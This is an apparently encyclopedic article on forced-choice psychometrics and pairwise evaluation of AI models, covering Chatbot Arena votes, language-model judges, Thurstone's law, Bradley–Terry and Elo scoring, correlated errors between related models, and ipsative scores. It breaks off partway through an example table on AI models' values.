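# Forced-choice psychometrics and the pairwise evaluation of AI models

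## Rating, choosing, and who gets the score

Forced choice is a question format in which a person must choose between options or rank them instead of rating each one separately. It belongs to psychometrics, the branch of psychology that develops and tests measures of attributes such as personality, attitudes and ability. Psychologists have used it for decades, especially in personality questionnaires for work and education, because people use ordinary rating scales differently and can easily use them to present themselves as better than they are. Developers now rank AI models with much the same format. They show a person or another AI model two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and compute the ranking from many such choices. Researchers also give the models themselves forced-choice questionnaires to learn about their traits or values.

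### One statement or several

A typical rating item is a short statement, such as "I am careful over detail", with a scale that might run from 1, "very inaccurate", to 7, "very accurate". Psychologists call this a Likert item. The number the respondent marks is an absolute judgment, because they rate the statement by their own idea of what "very accurate" means, without comparing it to other statements.

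A forced-choice questionnaire presents its statements together, in blocks. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, give a block of four in which each statement concerns a different attribute. The respondent marks the one "most like me" and the one "least like me". An imaginary respondent might answer the four statements in the two formats like this:

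| Statement | Rating, 1 to 7 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| I manage to relax easily | 6 | |
| I am careful over detail | 7 | most like me |
| I enjoy working with others | 5 | least like me |
| I set high personal standards | 6 | |

A second respondent who rated the same statements 2, 3, 1 and 2 would make the same two marks. The block records how a person orders the statements but not how highly they rate them overall. This is the format's attraction and also its oldest difficulty, because simply counting these choices produces ipsative scores, which show only how one person's traits stand relative to each other.

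The smallest block is a pair. Brown (2016), in *Item Response Models for Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, illustrates it with "I am relaxed most of the time" and "I do things according to a plan". For larger blocks, Abad, Kreitchmann and colleagues (2025), in their review of the field, *Pruebas de Elección Forzosa*, distinguish picking one statement, marking the most and least fitting, and ranking them all. Every such answer can be broken down into pairs. A full ranking of four statements gives the order of six pairs, while the two marks in the table give the order of five, since they leave open whether the respondent would put relaxing easily before high standards. In a softer variant, graded forced choice, the respondent indicates how much better one statement in a pair fits than the other.

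### What goes wrong with ratings

Researchers who use rating scales assume that everyone reads the labels alike. They seldom test this, according to Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, and existing tests suggest that people do not. Some respondents avoid the ends of the scale and others favour them, so a 5 from one person and a 7 from another may express the same conviction. Some respondents agree with nearly anything, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. They may accept both "I keep my paperwork in order" and "My paperwork is always in disarray".

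Other distortions are easiest to see when people rate someone else. Lenient raters give everybody and everything higher marks, and severe raters give lower ones. In the halo effect, a manager who thinks well of an employee on one point that seems important also gives high marks on all the others. When something depends on the result, respondents tend to give the answers they expect to make a good impression, which is known as socially desirable responding.

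Choosing deals with most of these biases fairly directly. Respondents can't agree with every statement in a block, which prevents acquiescence. Leniency raises all the statements together, so it doesn't change their order. A plain choice has no scale labels to misread, though the graded variant brings some back. Evidence on halo comes from a 2007 study by the psychologist Dave Bartram, cited by Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, in which line managers described their staff. When the managers had to choose between statements, their judgments correlated up to 50 percent more strongly with related personal attributes of the staff than ratings did. Because the managers were judging other people, the study is more relevant to AI judges than most of the questionnaire literature.

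Social desirability is harder to control, because the forced-choice format alone does little against it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) estimated how desirable each statement in a personality inventory sounds, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Respect others" scored 9.00 and "Get back at others" scored 1.03, so anyone choosing between them can see which to pick. They therefore paired "Respect others" with "Remain calm under pressure", which also scored 9.00. Whatever resistance to faking forced choice has depends heavily on this kind of matching.

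### Traits that nobody observes

Traits such as conscientiousness are latent, meaning that psychologists can't observe them directly and have to infer them from answers in either format. Their main tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that relate the probability of each possible answer to the respondent's level on the trait and to features of the statement. These features include how strongly agreement depends on the trait and how high the trait level must be before agreement becomes likely. Once psychologists have estimated these features from many people's answers, they can find the trait level that best explains one person's answers, with a margin of error. The American SAT and PISA, the international survey of school achievement, both use IRT models. Forced choice adds a step because the psychologist sees only which statement the respondent picked. In forced-choice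 models, each statement has a momentary value for the respondent, called its utility, which depends partly on the respondent's traits, and the respondent is assumed to pick the statement with the higher utility. Brown lists six such models.

### Three set-ups with AI models

The best-known comparison of AI models began as a research project at UC Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website, open since April 2023, where a visitor types any request and receives answers from two models side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad", so the choice is not strictly forced. The site names the models only after the vote. The designers chose pairs because it is difficult to set a grading rubric that so many visitors will apply consistently, a problem familiar to psychometricians.

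The operators have since renamed the site Arena. It had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and Arena's *$100M in eight months* (2026) puts the total above 82 million. Only votes on anonymous models count towards the official ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The company computes the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score. The gap between two models' scores determines the odds that one beats the other. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points, Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon third with 1513. It adds that the seven-point gap between the first two is within the margin of error, and that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences.

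Other developers have applied the format to specialised work. *DSArena* (2026) applies it to complete data-analysis reports and describes two forerunners. Copilot Arena collects programmers' choices between code completions, and SciArena collects choices between long answers to questions about the scientific literature.

Human votes are costly, so many evaluators use a language model as the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) examines AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark of this type. Every model under test answers the same instructions. For each instruction, the judge receives the model's answer and the answer of a fixed baseline model, and must choose the better one by giving its label. The software records the probability that the judge assigns to each label, so a verdict can fall anywhere between a certain win and a certain loss. AlpacaEval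 ranks models by win rate, which is the average verdict over all instructions. It never compares the models under test directly with each other. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline and main judge. That model is now old, but the procedure is the same with any judge.

A language model can also answer a questionnaire about itself. Okada and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 60 statements about the "Big Five" personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness to experience. The models rated all 60 on a seven-point scale, and also compared them as 30 pairs in the graded format. Each model did this in the role of 50 invented characters with known personality profiles, once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make a really good impression, for a total of 1,800 questionnaires. Using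 invented characters let the researchers check the estimated profiles against known ones, but it also means that the scores describe a model playing a part. Okada and colleagues treat the scores as tendencies in answering standardised prompts, not as evidence that a model has inner dispositions like a person's.

### Measuring the chooser or the things chosen

Much of the theory behind these set-ups goes back to the psychologist Louis L. Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which shows how to place things on a scale when no physical measure of them exists. His examples include handwriting specimens, children's drawings and opinions on disputed public issues. An observer repeatedly compares the specimens two at a time, and the proportions of wins determine each specimen's position on the scale, while the observer gets no position. Thurstone knew that the same person judges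 the same pair differently on different occasions, and that someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. He attributed this variation to the specimen, as a spread around its usual position, so an ambiguous drawing has a wide spread and a clear one has a narrow spread.

Psychologists use forced-choice questionnaires to measure the person choosing between the statements, not to find out whether planning beats relaxation in general. Brown calls the questionnaire models "person-centric" and models of Thurstone's original sort "stimulus-centric", mentioning marketing and economics as fields that use the latter to study products and the like. Both rely on the same theories of choice, but psychologists are trying to measure the variation between people that a marketing researcher would average away.

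Suppose that 1,000 people choose between the statement about being relaxed and the one about following a plan, and 700 choose the plan. Somebody scaling the statements is interested in the 70 percent. A psychologist uses that figure to help calibrate the pair, but is mainly interested in which 700 people chose the plan. If all 1,000 had chosen it, the order of the two statements would be beyond doubt, but the psychologist would have learned nothing about how the people differ. A pair can be excellent for one purpose and worthless for the other, so measuring people requires its own choice of statements, designs and models.

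Arenas and judge benchmarks return to Thurstone's approach. AI models' answers replace the handwriting specimens, and the models get the scores. The voter's tastes and standards, which a questionnaire would try to measure, become a source of error. Thurstone saw part of the danger when he extended his law from one observer to a group. He thought the extension was safe for practical purposes as long as the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a specimen. A public arena pools votes from a very large and mixed group. If half of its visitors love long answers and the other half hate them, a single score per model won't reflect the preferences of either half.

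Voters' judgments on Arena can change even when the models don't. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed, so any trend had to come from the voters, their requests or the website. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 percent. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Unlike a choice between two answers, a "both are bad" vote depends on an absolute standard, as a mark on a seven-point scale does, and that standard gradually rose.

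The rise also appeared among repeated votes from the same voter, although the data identify voters only by network address. The main rival explanation is that requests got harder. Chen and colleagues controlled for difficulty, but the public log contains no request texts, so they had to use labels assigned by a language model. The pattern is still what the psychologists' case for forced choice predicts, since a judge's severity affects both options and cancels out when the judge compares them.

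A bias that affects the two options unequally does not cancel out in a comparison. Language-model judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so Xu and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders to counter this.

Psychometric results about the act of comparing apply wherever someone makes comparisons, including in arenas. The results about inferring a trait from a respondent's own choices, along with the concerns about ipsative scores and faking, apply directly only when a model answers about itself, because an arena voter has no trait score to inflate.

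| Set-up | Who chooses | What the chooser compares | What gets the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | Two anonymous models' answers to the visitor's request | The models that wrote the answers |
| AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks | A language model as judge | A tested model's answer and a baseline model's answer | The tested model |
| Forced-choice questionnaire for AI models | The language model as respondent | Statements about traits or values | The model that chooses |

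## From pairwise choices to scores: Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry model

An arena's raw data are counts of how often each model beat each of the others. Turning these counts into scores requires a model of how a comparison produces a winner. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment is one such model, and the Bradley–Terry model that Arena uses is closely related. Both predict results even for pairs that have never been compared, and Arena's votes show where those predictions are wrong.

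### The law of comparative judgment

Suppose a voter compares answers from two AI models, 1 and 2. In Thurstone's law, each answer's utility follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around its typical value. The typical utilities, s₁ and s₂, will become the scores. The standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, measure how widely each utility varies. Statisticians call the momentary departures from the typical value "errors", although they include taste and mood as well as mistakes. The two errors in one comparison may be correlated, with correlation r.

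The voter picks the answer with the higher utility, so only the sign of the difference matters. If the two utilities are jointly normal, their difference is normal too. Its mean is s₁ − s₂, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂. Model 1 wins whenever the difference is above zero, which has the probability

P(1 beats 2) = Φ( (s₁ − s₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

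Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is about 84 percent.

Thurstone ran the calculation backwards, because an experimenter sees the wins and wants the scores. If option 1 wins 75 percent of the time, a table of the normal distribution gives z = 0.674. The gap then follows from the law as it appears in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, another of his papers:

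s₁ − s₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The term with r matters a lot for AI models. A voter in a generous mood sees both answers as better, which makes r positive. The errors' shared part cancels when one answer's value is subtracted from the other's, so the difference varies less and the better answer wins more often. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually good specimen makes the one beside it look worse and r is negative. He thought contrast was slight for complex specimens such as handwriting or children's drawings, and that it was safe to assume r = 0 for them.

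### From the general law to Case V

The full form of the law has more unknowns than the data can determine. Five drawings make ten pairs, so an experiment yields ten proportions. If each pair can have its own correlation, there are ten correlations to estimate as well as the scores. Thurstone called the problem "insoluble" in this form and set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions.

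| Case | Standard deviations | Correlation of errors | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | may differ | the same for every pair | one observer judges each pair many times |
| II | may differ | the same for every pair | many observers judge each pair once |
| III | may differ | zero | |
| IV | differ only slightly | zero | the equation becomes linear |
| V | equal | zero | only the scores remain to estimate |

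Under Case I, five drawings are just enough. They give ten equations, one for each pair. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so one drawing can set both, which leaves nine unknowns: four scores, four standard deviations and one correlation. Case V reduces the formula to Φ((s₁ − s₂)/(σ√2)). Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal standard deviations without an experimental test.

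His paper *Equally Often Noticed Differences* explains that two gaps of the same size produce the same win rate only if the standard deviations match. With a gap of one unit, the better option wins 76 percent of the time if both options have a standard deviation of 1, but only 67 percent if one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 2. An AI model that is brilliant on some requests and poor on others could therefore beat a weak rival less often than a steadier model with the same typical utility.

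Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V requires the correlations between utilities to be equal, but not necessarily zero. If every correlation is r, every difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), and the choice of unit absorbs this constant. Mosteller could readily imagine attitude statements whose utilities correlate at 0.34, 0.38 and 0.42, but hardly a set in which every correlation is zero. A voter's generous moods therefore don't violate Case V if they affect every pair alike, but the assumption fails when some pairs share more of their errors than others.

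### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Equivalently, the score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds (wins divided by losses). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Analysts usually prefer this model to the normal version because it is easier to compute and because the logistic distribution has heavier tails, so it allows for more upsets and fits real contests better (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*).

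Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model belong to the same family. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) defines this family by giving each option a fixed utility plus a random error, where all the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Normal errors lead to Case V, while errors from the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on one side, lead to Bradley–Terry. The choice between the two models makes little practical difference, since their predictions differ by at most 0.02, according to Brown. Both models assume that errors are independent and have the same spread for every option, and this assumption matters far more than the shape of the error distribution.

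Leaderboards usually report Bradley–Terry scores as Elo points, named after the chess rating system. The difference between two models' Elo scores is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. Odds of 10 to 1 therefore correspond to 400 points, and one unit of the logistic score corresponds to about 174. A win rate of 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, corresponds to about 191 points (400 × log₁₀ 3).

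Suppose model A beats model B 75 percent of the time, B beats model C 60 percent of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating C are the product of the other two odds, so the Elo gaps add. Under Case V, the z-values add.

| Pair | Win rate | Odds | Elo gap | z-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, observed | 75% | 3.0 | 191 | 0.674 |
| B over C, observed | 60% | 1.5 | 70 | 0.253 |
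| A over C, predicted | 81.8% (Bradley–Terry), 82.3% (Case V) | 4.5 | 261 | 0.928 |

The same arithmetic converts leaderboard gaps into win rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon implies that Carbon wins about 51 percent of their contests.

Real votes are never this consistent. The customary remedy was to average each option's z-values over all its opponents, which Mosteller showed minimizes the total squared disagreement between the score differences and the observed z-values. This method handled lopsided pairs badly because z grows without limit as a win rate approaches 100 percent, so users generally threw out values beyond about 2. Analysts now mostly use maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable.

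Maximum likelihood produces a ranking even when no set of scores fits the win rates. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructs a case in which the win rates are roughly 60 percent for A over B, 60 percent for A over C, and 88 percent for B over C. If each pair meets 100 times, A has 120 wins and B has 128. When every pair meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks by total wins, so it puts B first even though A beats each of the others more often than it loses.

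Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop, as they do in the worked example, where log 3 plus log 1.5 minus log 4.5 is zero. In Xing's case, the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to about 2. The majorities there still agree on the order A, B, C, so win rates can violate the condition without the preferences being circular. But Bradley–Terry and Case V both require strong stochastic transitivity, which here means that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. A beats C only 60 percent of the time, well short of the required 88 percent.

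Xing tested the condition on an early Arena data set, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models after dropping ties and pairs with few votes. Any set of scores would leave at least 4.2 percent of the log-odds unexplained. Sampling noise alone would leave 2.5 percent unexplained on average, and more than 3.5 percent only one time in twenty. The misfit is real but small, about 0.0013 bits per vote after correction for noise, compared with the maximum of one bit that a vote can carry. Because this figure is an average over all pairs, it could hide larger errors in a few of them.

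### Where one score per model fails

Choice theorists have long suspected that a single score per option poorly predicts choices between similar options. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu considered a choice between two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener compares them on the few details in which they differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. A choice between either recording and a different kind of option depends more on taste. AI models also include near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or larger and smaller models of one generation, so comparisons between them may show the same pattern.

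In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction on 1.8 million Arena votes for 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they labelled each pair of models as two versions of one model, two sizes of one generation, two other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They set the log-odds of a win equal to the score gap times a multiplier, which was fixed at 1 for unrelated pairs and could differ for each kind of related pair. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, every multiplier would be 1.

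Votes were more decisive than the scores implied in all three groups of related models. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the scores predicted (95 percent interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier was 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) for different-sized models of one generation and 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) for other models from one lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent.

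For example, the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) beat the version with 8 billion in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive votes. Their results against the same other models implied that the larger version would win 60.3 percent. The direct votes correspond to a gap of about 105 Elo points, and the indirect results to about 73.

Of the many checks Bakshi and colleagues ran, the choice of tie rule affected the results more than most. Votes between versions of the same model ended in ties 44 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models, so the count depends on how the analyst treats ties.

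| Treatment of the votes | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half a win each, as on Arena | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Ties dropped, separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties dropped, each model's first four weeks left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Every multiplier stays above 1, but keeping ties in moves the one for versions nearly halfway to 1. Arena samples new models heavily at launch, often against their predecessors, so a drift in voters' habits could look like a family effect. The last two rows check for this. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other showed no such effect, with a multiplier of 0.99. A smaller set of votes on newer models from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these three differ clearly from 1, but there are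 too few votes to tell whether each one does separately.

### Correlated errors

Under the law of comparative judgment, these multipliers can be read as correlations between models' errors. If all the standard deviations equal σ and the correlation r differs between pairs, the standard deviation of the difference is σ√(2(1 − r)). This shrinks as r rises, so the same score gap produces more lopsided votes. If the errors of unrelated models are uncorrelated, the multipliers of 1.37, 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. Unrelated models probably share some errors too, since they learn from overlapping data. If their correlation is 0.3, the three correlations rise to 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

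Such correlations could come from voters' tastes in style. A voter who dislikes bulleted lists marks down both members of a family that uses them, so the dislike cancels when the two are compared, but it can decide the vote when either is compared with a model that writes in paragraphs. Mosteller's relaxed version of Case V cannot accommodate these correlations because they vary from pair to pair. They also weaken Thurstone's case for assuming r = 0 with complex specimens. He was thinking mainly of contrast within a pair, and his handwriting samples were not grouped into families, as models from the same laboratory are.

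Some further evidence comes from PRISM, a data set in which 1,396 people rated up to four AI answers on one screen with a slider from 1 to 100. Researchers can examine errors directly in ratings of individual answers, but not in choices. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating and found that the remaining variation correlated at 0.50 between versions of one model, 0.33 between models from the same lab, 0.27 between different sizes of a model, and 0.14 between unrelated models. The 0.50 figure is based on only two pairs of versions, but related models did correlate more than unrelated ones, as they should if the correlated-error interpretation is right.

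The cause of the correlation is less clear. Voters may differ in how much they like a family's style, or related models may do well and badly on the same requests. Bakshi and colleagues showed four language-model judges menus of three answers. If near-copies share errors, adding a near-copy of an answer should take votes mainly from that answer and few from an unrelated one. Pooled over 200 requests, the unrelated answer's log-odds against the original rose by 0.10, as predicted. Within single requests, the average rise was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Shared strengths and weaknesses across requests therefore probably explain part of the correlation. The distinction matters little for a leaderboard, because a score that averages over requests also counts variation in a model's performance across requests as error.

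Xing had proposed another reason why the steepness might vary between pairs. Voters have limited attention, so they can split almost evenly when a large difference is hard to notice. This may well happen with subtle factual errors. But it suggests that votes between near-copies, which are hard to tell apart, should be less decisive than the scores imply, and on Arena they are more decisive.

### Leaderboard order and release decisions

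The errors hardly change the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues added multipliers for related pairs and a correction for ties between them, scores moved by an average of 2.2 Elo points and by at most 8. No model shifted by more than three places, and no two closely related models swapped order. About 89 percent of the votes are between unrelated models, and these votes largely determine the scores. The assumption of equal, uncorrelated errors matters little for somebody choosing among products from different companies.

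A lab about to replace an old version of a model with a new one, by contrast, wants to know how often users will prefer the new version, and the scores misstate this kind of comparison most. They still identify the right winner, since a multiplier above 1 widens a gap without reversing it, but they understate the improvement voters see. On votes held out of the fitting, Bakshi and colleagues found that the scores put the log-odds between related models about 9 percent too close to even.

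Collecting more votes against unrelated opponents doesn't remove the bias in a new version's predicted win rate against the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, Bradley–Terry scores from such votes predicted this win rate with a typical error of 3.9 percentage points after 300 votes and 2.7 after 3,000, because about 2.5 points of it were bias. With direct votes between the two versions, the error was 2.8 points after 300 votes and 0.9 after 3,000. The simulations assume that the multipliers are correct, so they illustrate the consequences of the effect but add no evidence for it.

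Running the two versions against each other is simpler than applying the published multipliers to leaderboard scores, and it avoids a problem with reusing multipliers. When Bakshi and colleagues estimated multipliers on earlier votes and applied them unchanged to newer models, the predictions became too lopsided, and any gain in accuracy was too small to confirm.

The same question arises when developers train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it learns. Developers build these models by fitting Bradley–Terry to human preferences, and the two answers in a comparison often come from the same chatbot. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in 177,467 human comparisons of text summaries and found a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from one model. In the part of the data that the original developers had used for training, the multiplier was 1.02, which is almost no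 effect. Bakshi and colleagues treat the test as inconclusive.

### What pairs alone cannot reveal

Dropping the family labels and estimating a correlation for every pair from the votes does not work. Thurstone's count of unknowns already suggests this, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. For any three or more options with jointly normal utilities, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict exactly the same pairwise win rates, so even unlimited votes could not distinguish them.

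When three options are equally good, for example, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations between their errors, so those correlations can't be estimated from pairwise votes. Asking people to choose the best of three does provide information about them. If all the errors are independent and equally variable, each option wins a third of the time. If two of the options have errors that correlate at 0.5, the third option wins about 38.5 percent of the time, and its share rises towards half as the other two approach perfect copies. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices identify the whole correlation structure, apart from the arbitrary origin and unit.

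Xing found a related limit. If every pair can have its own steepness and its own bias towards one side, an analyst can fit the votes perfectly with any set of scores. A 50–50 split may mean that two answers are equally good or that voters missed an important difference, and more votes of the same kind won't settle which.

Analysts who want to estimate correlations from pairwise data therefore have to make assumptions. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes two approaches. Analysts can restrict the correlations, as Thurstone did, or explain them all through a few shared factors. Ameli and colleagues applied the factor approach to Arena. They showed that many sets of correlations fit the data equally well but all give the same variance for the difference between each pair of models, and they used this variance to group models by similarity. When Bakshi and colleagues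 compared the approaches, their six parameters for related pairs predicted unseen votes better than the factor model, which needed four extra parameters for every AI model. The votes alone had been a poor guide to which pairs to treat as related, and public information about who built each model was more useful.

Questionnaire designers solve the same problem in much the same way. A respondent's utilities for two statements about orderliness are correlated because both depend on how orderly the respondent is. Brown notes that this correlation violates the independence assumption behind Bradley–Terry, and that including the traits in the model fixes the problem because the remaining variation can plausibly be independent. The designer knows in advance which trait each statement is meant to measure, just as Bakshi and colleagues knew which lab had built each model. The correlation distorts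 the scores of interest on Arena, whereas in a questionnaire it reflects the traits the designer wants to measure.

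## Ipsative scores: rankings within one respondent read as differences between respondents

Psychologists traditionally score a forced-choice questionnaire without a statistical model, by counting how often a respondent prefers the statements belonging to each trait. Researchers do something similar when they rank an AI model's values by how often each one wins. Such counts can describe the order of one respondent's traits quite well, but using them to compare respondents causes problems.

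### Four points per block

In classical scoring of a four-statement block, the statement marked "most like me" adds two points to its trait's scale, the one marked "least like me" adds none, and the other two add one each. A respondent who puts being careful over detail first and working with others last gets these points:

| Statement | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I manage to relax easily | | 1 |
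| I am careful over detail | most like me | 2 |
| I enjoy working with others | least like me | 0 |
| I set high personal standards | | 1 |

The points in each block add up to four, whichever statements the respondent marks. After 20 blocks, every respondent has 80 points, and respondents differ only in how those points are spread across the scales. Someone who would rate the statements high and someone who would rate them low get identical points if they rank the statements in the same order.

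Scores are ipsative if they add up to the same constant for every respondent. Clemans (1966) adopted this definition in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures* for a term coined by the psychologist Raymond Cattell. Cattell distinguished three kinds of score. A raw score depends on no other score, a normative score depends on how other people did, and an ipsative score depends on the same person's other scores. Ipsative scores don't require forced choice, since subtracting each person's own average from their ordinary ratings also produces them.

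Clemans applied this conversion to the scores of ten fictitious graduate students, after putting every attribute on a scale with a mean of 50. One student had 58 on a qualifying examination and another had 50. Most of the first student's other scores were above 58 and most of the second's were below 50, so the conversion reversed their order on the examination, giving the first 23.5 and the second 29.2. All ten students were in the same year of study, but year of study became the attribute with the widest spread, ranging from 14.5 to 35, only because they differed on the other attributes.

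Nobody can score high, or low, on every scale of an ipsative questionnaire. Before the term "ipsative" existed, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned users of their early questionnaire about six values that an apathetic person's highest value may be weaker than the lowest value of someone who cares intensely about all six. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares repeat an example from the psychologist Lou Hicks, in which a group of scientists may get a low average on an aesthetic scale simply because their average on a theoretical scale is very high. The scientists may care about beauty as much as anyone else does, but we can't tell from the scores whether they do.

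### Sums that must be zero

The other consequences follow from a short calculation. Call a respondent's scores on k scales x₁ to xₖ, and their total T. Because T is the same for everybody, it cannot vary together with anything, so its covariance with every scale is zero. For the first scale:

cov(x₁, T) = var(x₁) + cov(x₁, x₂) + … + cov(x₁, xₖ) = 0

Each scale's variance is positive, so its covariances with the other scales must add up to a negative number of the same size. If all the scales have equal variances, dividing by the variance shows that each scale's correlations with the other k − 1 scales add up to −1. The average correlation is therefore −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three scales and about −0.03 for thirty. This holds even if the underlying traits are strongly positively correlated across people.

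The same argument applies to any outside criterion y, such as job performance:

cov(y, x₁) + … + cov(y, xₖ) = cov(y, T) = 0

If some scales seem to predict good performance, others must seem to predict bad performance. Clemans calculated the effect for 129 students at the University of Washington, using six entrance tests and their grades over the next two years.

| Test | Correlation with grades, original scores | Correlation with grades, ipsative scores |
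|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Mechanical knowledge | −0.02 | −0.37 |
| Spelling | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Social studies | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Quantitative aptitude | 0.31 | −0.02 |

The ipsative covariances add up to exactly zero, while the correlations do so only roughly because the six variances differ. Mechanical knowledge was almost unrelated to grades, but in ipsative form it looks like a handicap, since a student who is weak on the other five tests gets a relatively high score on it. Mathematics did predict grades, but appears irrelevant in ipsative form.

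Ipsative scores can still predict grades to some extent. The best weighted combination of all six had a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.59 for the original scores. But the social studies test alone did better than the ipsative combination, at 0.53, and whether an individual ipsative score correlates positively or negatively with grades is a poor guide to what helps a student.

The usual reliability checks are also less trustworthy, because they assume that a consistent person answers statements about the same trait consistently. In a forced-choice questionnaire, a statement's rank depends on the other statements in its block, so a consistent person may rank one statement about a trait first and another last. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares cite one researcher who found that the standard statistic understates the reliability of such questionnaires, and others who concluded that the questionnaires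 look more reliable than they are.

### How far more scales help

Defenders of ipsative questionnaires reply that the scores are distorted little when there are many weakly related scales. Few people are high or low on nearly all of thirty separate traits, so subtracting each person's average changes little. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares report several studies of carefully designed questionnaires with 30 or more traits, in which ipsative and normative scores ranked people in largely the same order on each trait. They say that having many scales reduces the problem but does not solve it. Hontangas, in *Traditional scores versus IRT estimates on forced-choice tests*, describes the opposing position, that ipsative scores are acceptable in counselling, where only one person's profile matters, but not for choosing between job applicants.

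A formula from Clemans's monograph shows when the defence works. Suppose that every pair of traits has the same correlation, a, across people. The correlation between people's original scores on a trait and their ipsative scores on it is then √((k − 1)(1 − a)/k), which gives these values:

| Correlation between traits | 3 scales | 16 scales | 30 scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
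| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Almost nothing is lost with thirty unrelated traits, but if the traits correlate at 0.5, the figure cannot exceed 0.71, however many scales the designer adds. These values are a best case because they assume that the questionnaire subtracts each person's average exactly, and counting choices does this only approximately.

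Ipsative scores can't be used to tell which row of the table applies. Clemans proved that if all the traits correlate equally, the ipsative scores correlate at −1/(k − 1), whatever the common correlation was. Using the defence therefore requires evidence from outside the questionnaire that the traits are weakly related. That evidence is missing for AI models. If some developers train their models more thoroughly than others on every value, the values will correlate across models, and the lower rows of the table will apply.

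### Three models and their honesty

Suppose that an observer could somehow see how strongly three values influence each of three AI models, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Honesty | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Order of its values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness |
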